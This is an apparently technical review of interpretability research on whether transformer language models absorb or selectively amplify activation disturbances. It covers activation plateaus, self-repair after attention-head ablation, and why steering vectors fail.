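The first tests, from 2024, used small models and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took ten-token texts and rotated the last token's activation, near the start of GPT-2 small, towards a random direction. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, the probabilities began to change at once.

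Dilution can't easily explain this difference, since the same later layers dilute a push from either starting point. The explanation also can't be that no component responds to random pushes, because the same pushes had an effect when applied to the artificial activations. The result therefore supports some kind of correction around natural activations, but it doesn't distinguish the absorbing view from the selective one. Heimersheim also conceded that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never normally produces.

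A second finding, that pushes towards another real activation took effect earlier than pushes towards an artificial one, seemed to favour the selective view. However, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, noticed that each push partly erased the original activation, because it was the target activation minus the original. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. In a later edit to the 2024 report, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in the second finding.

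In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one text to its value on another. They used open models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of texts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". The output stayed close to that of the first text for a while, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, the jump was steeper in larger models and in models that had trained for longer. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved, so models learn these plateaus during training.

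The output also changed almost proportionally between texts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust". A strict threshold on every feature would have produced a jump here too. Both results fit the selective view if small differences in meaning pass through gradually and large ones cross a boundary. Janiak and colleagues saw no such regions in Google's Gemma, but the 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

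### What makes a plateau flat

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that every layer they examined in GPT-2 Large made the plateaus flatter and the jump between them steeper. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed while moving the activation, but little changed when they held the attention outputs fixed instead.

They also repeated the experiment on the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed normalisation, and the curves were almost identical. This is evidence that normalisation doesn't cause the plateaus, although a model that once used normalisation might have learned a substitute for it.

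But flattening does not have to mean shrinking. If A and B are the outputs for the two texts and x is the output for an activation in between, Shinkle and Heimersheim measured

d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|).

Suppose A and B start 10 apart and x lies on the line between them, 2.5 from A, so d is 0.25. If later layers move B to 50 from A but leave x 2.5 from A, d falls to 0.05. The curve then looks much flatter near A, even though no layer has reduced the deviation.

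There is some evidence for this stretching. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that MLPs responded most strongly to small changes at the boundary between two plateaus. Layers may therefore create plateaus partly by enlarging the differences that cross a boundary, rather than by erasing those that don't. This matters for steering because a deviation can add to a second push at a later layer only if earlier layers haven't removed it.

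### Does the disturbance itself shrink?

In a 2025 study, Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether activations in Llama 3.1 8B return to their usual path after being disturbed. They found the two principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most across texts and layers. They then replaced the activation for a short film quotation with points on a grid in the plane of these components and tracked how it changed through later layers. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, it returned close to its usual path, but after replacements at layer 0 it often ended up far away. They describe this as attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but recovery was best in the middle of the model.

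Dilution wouldn't reduce the distance from the usual path, so if the activation really returned, later layers must have moved it back. Even then, two coordinates are little evidence about the other 4,094 dimensions. The replacement also set everything outside the plane to its average value, which deleted most of the information about the text. An activation that rejoins the usual path after this may have recovered only what most texts have in common at that depth. The experiment therefore supports the weaker form of the absorbing view, that layers pull activations towards usual states, but not the stronger form, that they restore the original activation.

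Dilution can explain only part of the decay that Hahami and colleagues found in the same model. It can explain why the two streams became more similar, but not why the part along the injected vector shrank, because they measured that part in absolute units. For it to shrink, some component of the model must have written the vector's negative.

But the part of a deviation along its original direction can shrink without the whole deviation shrinking. Suppose each layer turns the deviation by 30 degrees, always towards a new direction, without shortening it. The part along the original direction is then multiplied by 0.87 at every layer, so it decays exponentially, to 24% after 10 layers and 6% after 20.

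Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. For each layer, they calculated the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the layer's output responds to a tiny change in each number of its input. About 98% of the Jacobians' eigenvalues came in pairs that represent a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. They describe the first five layers of Llama 3.1 8B as almost pure rotators, though these layers also stretch some directions far more than others.

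Hahami and colleagues' other two measures are enough to calculate the whole deviation. If c is the cosine similarity of the two streams and q is the ratio of their lengths, the deviation's length as a share of the undisturbed stream is

√(1 + q² − 2qc).

With q = 1 and c = 0.98, the share is 0.2, so the deviation is 10 units long in a stream of length 50. If c later rises to 0.999 while the stream grows to a length of 250, the share falls to 0.045, which looks like recovery, but the deviation has grown slightly, to 11 units.

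There is also direct evidence that the effect of an injection moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Hahami and colleagues read a provisional answer from the last token at each layer in a five-sentence version of their localisation task. The answer named the injected sentence 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. The injected vector faded while its effect on the answer became clearer, which is hard to reconcile with a network that absorbs disturbances.

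### Noise of different sizes

Developers can shrink a model by pruning it, which means setting many of its weights to zero. Each pruned layer then passes a slightly wrong activation to the next. To see what happens to these errors, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to one layer's output in LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model. The noise was 1% as long as the activation vector, about the size of the error that pruning causes.

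Noise added in the early layers usually grew by the end of the model, but noise added in the middle and late layers mostly faded, and the residual stream turned back towards its undisturbed direction. The effect could differ considerably between layers only a few positions apart. Jing and colleagues conclude that the network actively absorbs the noise.

However, they measured the deviation as a share of the stream, so the later noise could appear to fade just because the stream grew. The growth of early noise is harder to explain this way, because the layers must have enlarged it faster than the stream grew.

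A second experiment seems to rule out dilution as the whole explanation. When Jing and colleagues reduced the noise to 0.01% of the activation's length, the share grew from every injection layer they show, including those where larger noise had faded. Dilution shrinks large and small noise by the same proportion, so it can't explain why only the larger noise faded. Jing and colleagues suggest that only larger noise engages the network's nonlinear parts, which return the activation to states the network normally produces.

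Rounding could produce the same reversal. Models often run on 16-bit numbers, which can change only in steps. Between 0.5 and 1, the steps are about 0.0005, several times larger than a 0.01% change. *Chaos in reason* reports that its smallest disturbances met a constant floor for this reason. The next table assumes that the layers halve disturbances of every size and that rounding adds an unrelated error of 0.05% of the stream.

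| Noise added | Left after halving | Measured with rounding error | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.502% | Halved |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.071% | Reduced by 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.050% | Five times as large |

Jing and colleagues argue that the gradual transition between fading and growth rules out numerical artefacts, but the transition in the table is also gradual. Repeating the test with 32-bit numbers would settle this. *Chaos in reason* found near-proportionality above its rounding floor (an exponent of 0.993, where 1 would be exact), which gives no sign that larger disturbances fade more.

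The measurement is still useful for pruning. Jing and colleagues used it to decide which layers could lose more weights, which improved the pruned models' text prediction (perplexity fell by 7.13%). A layer is safer to prune if its errors fade relative to the stream, whether through absorption or dilution. The results are less informative about steering, because noise of 1% turns an activation by only 0.6 degrees. A push of length 10 turns a stream activation of length 50 by 11 degrees, and the plateaus in GPT-2 small extended to about 40 degrees.

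### A few directions dominate what remains

Fernando and Guitchounts found that a very small disturbance can grow in some directions while fading in others. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to calculate what the whole network does to a tiny change at the start. They then measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the result. It was 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 4,096 possible directions, and 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

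They interpret this to mean that only about seven directions survive passing through Llama. But effective rank compares directions with each other and doesn't measure their absolute size, so a low value doesn't require the other directions to shrink. If a network enlarged one direction 30-fold and passed 99 others on unchanged, its effective rank would be only 2.2.

Other measurements suggest some shrinking of disturbances. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues corresponded to expansion. If a layer hardly reacted to a disturbance, all its eigenvalues would be close to 1, as they were in most layers of the untrained OLMo model. Trained layers therefore write outputs that oppose disturbances in many directions. This is evidence against the view that there is almost no correction, though the layers may also be clearing away information the model has already used.

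A network can shrink disturbances in most directions and still enlarge a random push. Suppose it enlarges seven of 4,096 directions 100-fold and erases the rest. A random push of length 1 has a length of about 0.04 within those seven directions, so it comes out with a length of about 4.

The narrowing also differs from that of a simple attractor, where the eigenvalues alone determine how fast each direction fades. When Fernando and Guitchounts kept the eigenvalues but removed the transfer from some directions into others, the effective rank in Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so much of the narrowing came from that transfer. The result broadly favours the selective view, because some directions matter far more than others, but it doesn't show that those directions stand for concepts.

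### Two errors of the same size

In GPT-2 small, errors of the same length can do different amounts of damage, so the network does not absorb all deviations alike. Gurnee (2024) showed this in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from the features they find, but with some error. Gurnee replaced real activations in the residual stream with rebuilt ones and compared the effect with that of random errors of equal length. Across two million tokens, the rebuilt activations changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, measured by KL divergence (how far two sets of probabilities differ). When Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, the effect was still more than twice as large.

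A commenter on the post suggested that thresholds remove random errors because these are spread thinly over thousands of features, while an autoencoder's error may change a few feature readings a lot. Another objected that random errors make a poor comparison because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random error falls mostly in directions where activations vary little, and the model may hardly respond to changes there.

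Lee and Heimersheim tested this objection with random errors that matched the natural variation in the model's activations. These errors had a much larger effect than ordinary random ones. On average, their effect was close to that of the autoencoder's errors, although the match varied considerably between layers. The autoencoder's errors therefore no longer looked unusual, but the result still contradicts the idea that layers absorb disturbances in general, because errors of the same length had very different effects depending on their direction.

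The reply weakened the case for thresholds on individual features. A quadratic formula that gives more weight to the directions of greatest natural variation could account for most of what Gurnee saw. Lee and Heimersheim also tested single features from several autoencoders. All had more effect than ordinary random directions, but some had less than random directions matched to natural variation. Features had more effect when their autoencoder used fewer features to describe each activation.

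Another result fits a threshold better than a quadratic formula. Lee and Heimersheim cite a finding by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, that removing a feature changes a model's output much more than doubling it. The two changes are equally long, so a quadratic formula would give them the same effect. A threshold that treats any strong reading as "present" would register the removal but not the doubling.

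### Single features against mixtures

The most careful test of whether models treat individual features specially is the 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. They took the last token's activation h at layer 2 for each of 30 five-token texts, and rotated it by an angle α towards a direction d of length 1 at right angles to it:

h(α) = cos(α) h + sin(α) |h| d.

Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so the push can't have an effect just by making the stream longer. They measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed streams at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation angle α at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance the weaker direction could produce.

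Next, they rotated activations towards mixtures of the two directions, d = cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂. If the plateau breaks at α₁ for the first direction and α₂ for the second, the model they fitted predicts the breaking angle α for a mixture from

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

When each axis is scaled by its own breaking point, this equation describes a circle if p is 2. As p increases, the circle bulges towards a square, forming a superellipse. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. An even mixture of the two also breaks it at 30 degrees if p is 2, but needs 32 degrees if p is 2.42 and 45 degrees if the thresholds are fully independent.

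With p = 2, the response to a mixture depends on a weighted average of the model's sensitivities to the two directions, so a mixture always has at least as much effect as the weaker feature alone. With a larger p, each feature alone can have more effect than an even mixture.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions came from matched prompts and covered concepts such as wealth, French and Python. MELBO searches without labels for the directions that have the largest effect on later layers. The random-difference directions were averages of the differences between unrelated texts, so they followed the natural pattern of variation but did not represent a concept.

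| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra length an even mixture needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

The random differences are the most important control because they address the objection to Gurnee's comparison. If natural variation alone explained the result, these directions should have scored as high as the contrastive ones, but they scored lower. Dilution can't explain the result either, since it weakens single directions and mixtures equally. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

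The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and when the researchers changed the layer, the type of text or the way they measured the response. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The evidence from MELBO is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2 and the method selects directions for their large effects. That selection alone might give them larger effects than their mixtures.

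To check that error correction produces a p above 2, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to a small denoising network devised by Dmitry Vaintrob. Its input has two of thousands of features switched on, plus noise, and it has to remove the noise using far fewer neurons than there are features. In the version with 8,192 features, a push along a single absent feature broke the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3. A push along an even mixture of two features had to reach 4.7, and a push in a random direction 5.9. So even a network that only removes noise let random pushes through once they were about 1.4 times as long as a push along a feature.

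This is the best available evidence for the selective view, and it counts against the idea that the network absorbs every deviation equally. But the selectivity is slight. At any given angle, a push along the wealth or gender direction had more effect than a random one on at least 63% of the texts, so up to 37% could be exceptions. A steering vector that blends two of the model's features would lose little of its effect.

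### Features or familiar states?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could also arise because layers return unusual activations to familiar states on the manifold. To tell these explanations apart, one could build an activation from real features in a combination that the model would not normally produce. This activation should have a normal plateau if each feature has its own threshold, but a weaker one if layers pull activations towards familiar states.

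In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations by taking the features that a sparse autoencoder found in a real activation and swapping each for another that is active about equally often, while keeping the original strengths. Random pushes took effect at smaller sizes from these artificial activations than from real ones. Choosing features that were also as similar to each other as those in real activations widened the plateaus, the ranges of push sizes that have little effect, but they were still narrower than those around real activations.

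This result favours the familiar-states explanation over the independent-thresholds one, at least in GPT-2 small. But the autoencoder's features may not be the ones the model uses, in which case the artificial activations were not made of real features. Errors in rebuilding activations from the features explained little of the difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried to find features by searching for directions with the highest p. In early tests, they found directions that had a high p but did not otherwise behave like features. A p above 2 may therefore be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

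Under both explanations, a steering vector should keep its effect through later layers if it moves the activation to a state the model would reach on some other text. The explanations differ when the vector adds a real feature where it doesn't normally occur, such as French grammar in the middle of Python code. With independent thresholds, a strong enough vector of this kind would have its full effect, but a pull towards familiar states would weaken it.

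## Do later components repair an ablation, or were they already opposing it?

An ablation can have little effect on a model's output even if no layer restores the residual stream to its original state. Later components may take over the ablated component's function, or they may already have been opposing its effect and do so less once it is removed. Researchers have debated these two explanations since 2022, mostly using a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John".

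### Backup heads, hydras and suppressors

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effects after the removal, and called the top eight "backup name movers".

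In the undisturbed model, four of these eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also found two "negative" heads that lower the score of whatever name they attend to. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

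McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They asked the model to complete 1,209 factual statements and ablated whole attention layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

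Repair describes only part of the response to ablation. Late MLPs normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. After ablations in the middle of the model, repair and this reduced opposition together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth. After ablation of layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped opposing the answer. The amount of compensation was also closely correlated with the lost direct effect across statements (R² = 0.92), as expected if the MLPs always subtract a fixed share of that effect.

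One of the negative heads in GPT-2 small suppresses words that earlier layers would repeat from the context. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers raise the score of "love". The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that score, which makes "war" more likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed that this rule explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The head is therefore useful even when nothing has been ablated. Without its direct effect, GPT-2 small would go from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

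The same rule produces apparent repair in the name task. When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" and subtract from its score. Once the name movers are ablated, the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads subtract less. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this reduction accounts for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads attend more to a name when the name movers aren't copying it, and they raise the score of the name they attend to. In this one task, then, some of the repair is reduced opposition and some comes from other heads taking over.

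One suppressing head can back up another. The two negative heads are in consecutive layers, and when the earlier one lowers a token's score, the later one has less to suppress. Ablating the earlier head therefore makes the later one suppress more.

Rushing and Nanda then looked beyond single tasks by ablating every attention head in Pythia-1B, an open research model, over a million tokens of its training text. They ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, it could make up for almost none of the lost contribution on one token and more than all of it on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

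Normalisation accounted for part of the repair, and much of the rest came from a few MLP neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The repairing neurons had often been opposing the head before the ablation and opposed it less afterwards. They also varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

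### Looking for heads that matter only after a failure

Two studies from 2026 tried to clarify this and reached different conclusions. Gong and colleagues start from the idea that some backups are dormant, so the usual methods miss them. A backup head that does nothing while the main heads work looks the same as a head that never does anything, because ablating either one changes nothing. They proved that no measurement of a single head in the intact model, whether of its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it, can always tell the two apart.

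Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate head twice. The researcher ablates it in the intact model, then ablates it again in a model from which the main heads are already missing. The score is

score = (size of its effect with the main heads gone) − (size of its effect with them present).

The size of an effect is the variance of the change in logit across all tokens, with each token weighted by its normal probability. It can therefore be measured without knowing the right answer. The example below simplifies this to the square of the change in one margin.

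| Later head | Effect of ablating it, main head present | Effect of ablating it, main head gone | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant backup, supplies 0.8 when needed | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper that always writes 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Counterweight that subtracts 0.7 from the main head's signal | +0.7 | 0 | −0.49 |

The backup now stands out, while the counterweight gets the lowest score, even though its reduced opposition also protects the margin after an ablation. A researcher who ranks heads by this score will find the ones that become more important but miss those that repaired the damage by reducing their opposition.

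The method also captures effects that involve several heads at once. Removing the main heads one at a time won't reveal a backup that starts only when two of them are missing. Gong and colleagues showed that the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with every combination of the removed heads, so researchers don't have to test each combination separately.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the new score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. Measuring the heads only after the removal gave about 76%, because many heads with large effects after the removal were already important before it.

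This is a slightly favourable test, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups for their effects after the same removal. But the result does not depend only on those labels. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight heads with the highest scores, the margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The method therefore found heads that contribute to the repair, including some that the original list had missed.

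The response was also specific to removing the name movers. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths whose removal did as much damage. Removing the 16 best matches did not bring out the same backups, and the ranking was no better than chance. When the normalisation factors were frozen, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects and became easier to distinguish from other heads, so the response was not a product of normalisation either.

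But these backups were already active in the intact model. Together, they added 0.57 to the right name's margin, and this rose in steps to 1.68 as the researchers removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues describe heads that wake up, but on average the backups were making a third of their eventual contribution before the ablation.

### A dose in place of a deletion

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components follow the same rule before and after an ablation, with no dormant repair mechanism switching on. They think researchers have missed this because a deletion tests the rule at only one point.

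They gave four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, one true and one false. The models had to judge each statement. In every model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict, and the researchers call these the core. Instead of deleting a core neuron, they set it to a chosen value v and placed that value on a scale:

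λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its normal value on the partner statement minus its normal value on the current one. A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its normal value on the partner statement. Suppose the neuron's normal value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

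| Value the researcher sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 (unchanged) | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |

Here, zero ablation doubles the signal on both statements and reverses it on the true one, rather than removing it. Mean and resample ablation also change the signal by different amounts on different texts, and the researcher doesn't choose those amounts. This could explain some of the erratic repair that Rushing and Nanda observed.

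At each dose, the researchers measured what later "directions" contributed to the right verdict. A direction here is a small part of the network with a fixed output vector, such as one MLP neuron or one output channel of an attention head. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement under the same treatment, and recorded how much the right verdict's margin fell. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contribution E approximately followed a straight line:

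E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant, own, is what the direction contributes through routes that don't involve the core. The slope, γ, is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with positive γ passes the core's signal on and is called a relay, while one with negative γ is called a counterweight.

A late neuron in Mistral 7B that raises the scores of words like "false" has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It lowers the margin of the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is neutral. When the core carries the wrong signal, the neuron's effect is close to zero, and other counterweights begin to support the right verdict. This apparent repair doesn't require a component to detect an error. A neuron that always pushes against the core hurts the right answer while the core is right, and helps it once a researcher has made the core wrong.

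Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and these comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 were then tested at ½ and −½, where they had a typical error of 9% of a direction's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond −1, where the core takes values it doesn't normally have, most responses levelled off.

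A direction's response tended to have a steeper slope when the direction's input weights more closely matched the core's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The same responses appeared in the models before instruction tuning, so pretraining had already produced them.

Ahmad and colleagues' upper limit of 4.5% on normalisation's share doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because the interventions were different. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, but swapping one value for another need not, and large doses sometimes lengthened it. Ahmad and colleagues say their limit doesn't apply to deletions.

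### How much the straight lines prove

The evidence for a fixed rule is good, but weaker than "68 of 81 fit the law" suggests, because a direction counted if its slope was reliable, even if the fit was poor. R² ranged from 0.07 to 0.99 in the simplest version of the analysis, which used one intercept per direction. Using separate intercepts for true and false statements raised the median R² to at least 0.82 in every model.

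The lines also describe averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, and averaging can hide sudden switches. Suppose a backup turns fully on when the core's signal falls to 95% of normal for one statement, 85% for the next, and so on down to 5%. Each response is a sudden jump, but the average over the ten statements rises steadily. Averaging could also hide switches in the stepwise increase that Gong and colleagues found as they removed more name movers.

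The link to the weights doesn't settle the question either, because all of a model's weights are fixed while it runs, including those of a backup that switches on only when another component fails. The match between weights predicts how strong a response is, but not whether it is opposition or support.

It is also unclear how much self-repair the counterweights explain overall. The researchers chose the 81 directions because the directions' output vectors promoted or suppressed words connected with truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. With the core fully reversed, the strongest counterweight in Gemma restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Its equivalent in Llama made almost no difference.

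### How far the two accounts really disagree

| | Gong and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main task | Completing a sentence with the right name | Judging whether a statement is true |
| Main models | GPT-2 small | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Intervention | Removing three attention heads | Setting one or two neurons to graded values |
| What they measured | How much more a head matters after the removal | How a direction's contribution changes with the dose |
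| What they could miss | Counterweights that fall silent | Directions unrelated to words about truth |

Given these differences, both could be right about their own cases. The two overlap only in GPT-2's name task, where Ahmad and colleagues also tried their method. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backups in this task are counterweights too, and that the well-known repair is only the release of a connection that was already active.

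Part of this disagreement is about what "counterweight" means. A negative slope means that a component contributes more as the core contributes less, not that it opposes the right answer in the intact model. A few of the 52 counterweights don't oppose it. For example, one direction in Mistral adds 0.22 to the right verdict's margin normally and 0.30 when the core is neutral. The eight backups in GPT-2 may be similar. If the name movers' normal output counts as a dose of 1 and their removal as 0, a line with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11 reproduces the backups' measured contributions of 0.57 and 1.68. By slope alone the backups would be counterweights, though together they support the right name with or without the name movers.

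"Standing opposition" therefore accurately describes the negative heads and the Mistral neuron that promotes "false", but it is misleading for the GPT-2 backups as a group. The backups are better described as heads that contribute less while other heads are doing the same job. McDougall and colleagues found that the two kinds of head change their attention in opposite directions when the name movers are active, which supports this distinction.

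We don't yet know whether any component reacts to the damage itself. Researchers could test this by turning down the three name movers together in small steps, with normalisation frozen, and recording each later head's activity on individual sentences.

| Later head | Contribution to the right name normally | As the name movers are turned down | If they are turned up to 150% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
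| Counterweight | Negative | Rises steadily to zero | Becomes more negative |
| Helper that is already active | Positive | Rises steadily | Falls |
| Dormant backup | Zero | Stays at zero, then jumps | Stays at zero |

A test for repair would also need sentences on which the name movers write little without any intervention. If a head responds only when an intervention weakens the signal, the case for a repair mechanism would be much stronger. Neither study reports this comparison for the eight backups.

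### Damping a signal and restoring an answer

The absorbing view predicts that later layers return a disturbed network to the state it would have been in. A counterweight makes the damage look smaller without restoring that state. Suppose the core writes 1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and a counterweight removes 40% of whatever the core writes. If a researcher halves the core's output on a true statement, the signal falls from 0.6 to 0.3 instead of from 1 to 0.5. The model still loses half its signal, as it would without the counterweight.

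Counterweights pull both verdicts towards the undecided point between them, whereas Hopfield's network pushes its units away from that point until they match a stored pattern or its opposite. A network with one attractor for "true" and another for "false" would have to strengthen a weakened signal, but in these experiments the counterweights weaken it further. They are evidence of negative feedback on the model's own predictions, which is useful for avoiding overconfidence, but they don't return the model to its earlier answer.

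The backup heads do restore the answer, because they can copy the names from the earlier tokens, where they are still present. This resembles the mouse's motor cortex, where a silenced hemisphere recovered its plan from the intact one. It supports compensation through redundancy, but it doesn't show that the network's activity would recover without a second copy.

A general clean-up mechanism should also respond to many kinds of damage. The heads that Gong and colleagues identified responded to the loss of the name movers but not to equally harmful removals of other heads. Different heads may respond to those removals. The finding suggests a collection of specific overlaps between components, which researchers would have to map one at a time, rather than a single process that pulls all activations towards normal states.

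### Why a model would learn to repair itself

Nobody ablates a model's heads in normal use, so parameters that help it survive ablation seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward networks that can cope. Components that were already opposing the ablated one don't need such an explanation, since restraining overconfident predictions is useful on ordinary text.

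Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference as an explanation for backups. On this hypothesis, each layer refines the prediction of the next token held in the residual stream, and several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job. An early component writes a signal that a name is needed. The first capable head supplies one and writes a second signal that keeps later heads from doing the same. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal is still in the stream and a later head responds to it, even though the model was never trained to handle ablations.

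Several observations fit this explanation. The backup name movers copy names on other texts without any ablation, so they are ordinary heads with a job of their own. They also started copying names in the name task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But this removes everything the layers in between had written, so it can't show which part had kept the backups from copying names. In another test, Rushing and Nanda added three times a head's output to that same head's input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as if the job had already been done, but other heads tested this way contributed more.

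McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the right name's score, and passed only the rest to the backups. Most backups hardly changed their behaviour, so they are not comparing the current guess with a better one, as the strictest version of iterative inference would require. Another part of the name movers' output suppresses the backups, which fits the idea of a separate "done" signal, though nobody has identified it.

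The hypothesis can't cover everything a model does. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that some basic heads are not repaired, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Some tasks also need a chain of different heads in a fixed order, which later layers can't easily repeat in full. However, Gong and colleagues found signs of repair for four groups of heads, including induction heads. In 11 of 12 tests, the heads whose effects grew most after a removal tended to carry more of the repair, but the pattern was weak, with an average rank agreement of only 0.12.

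Iterative inference is the explanation for self-repair that comes closest to an attractor, because many small steps reduce an error. But the steps lead towards a good prediction of the next token, not the activations the model would otherwise have had. Two quite different residual streams can give the same prediction, so the output could recover while the stream stays disturbed.

If later layers only offset part of a steering vector's effect, a stronger vector can make up for it. If they instead keep working out the answer from the text, they would counteract any vector that contradicts the text, even one that follows the model's own feature directions perfectly, but not a vector that the text supports. The evidence that layers do this comes from ablating attention heads, mostly in one small model completing sentences with names.

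## When steering fails, is correction the cause?

Steering fails often enough that researchers have measured the failures across dozens of models and hundreds of concepts. Error correction should keep the model's answer normal, and close to what it would have written without steering, until the steering is strong enough to overcome the correction. Few of the measured failures follow this pattern, which suggests that error correction doesn't cause most of them.

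### How often steering fails

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On many questions, the vector made the intended answer less likely. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other, so the failures depended more on the behaviours and questions than on the model.

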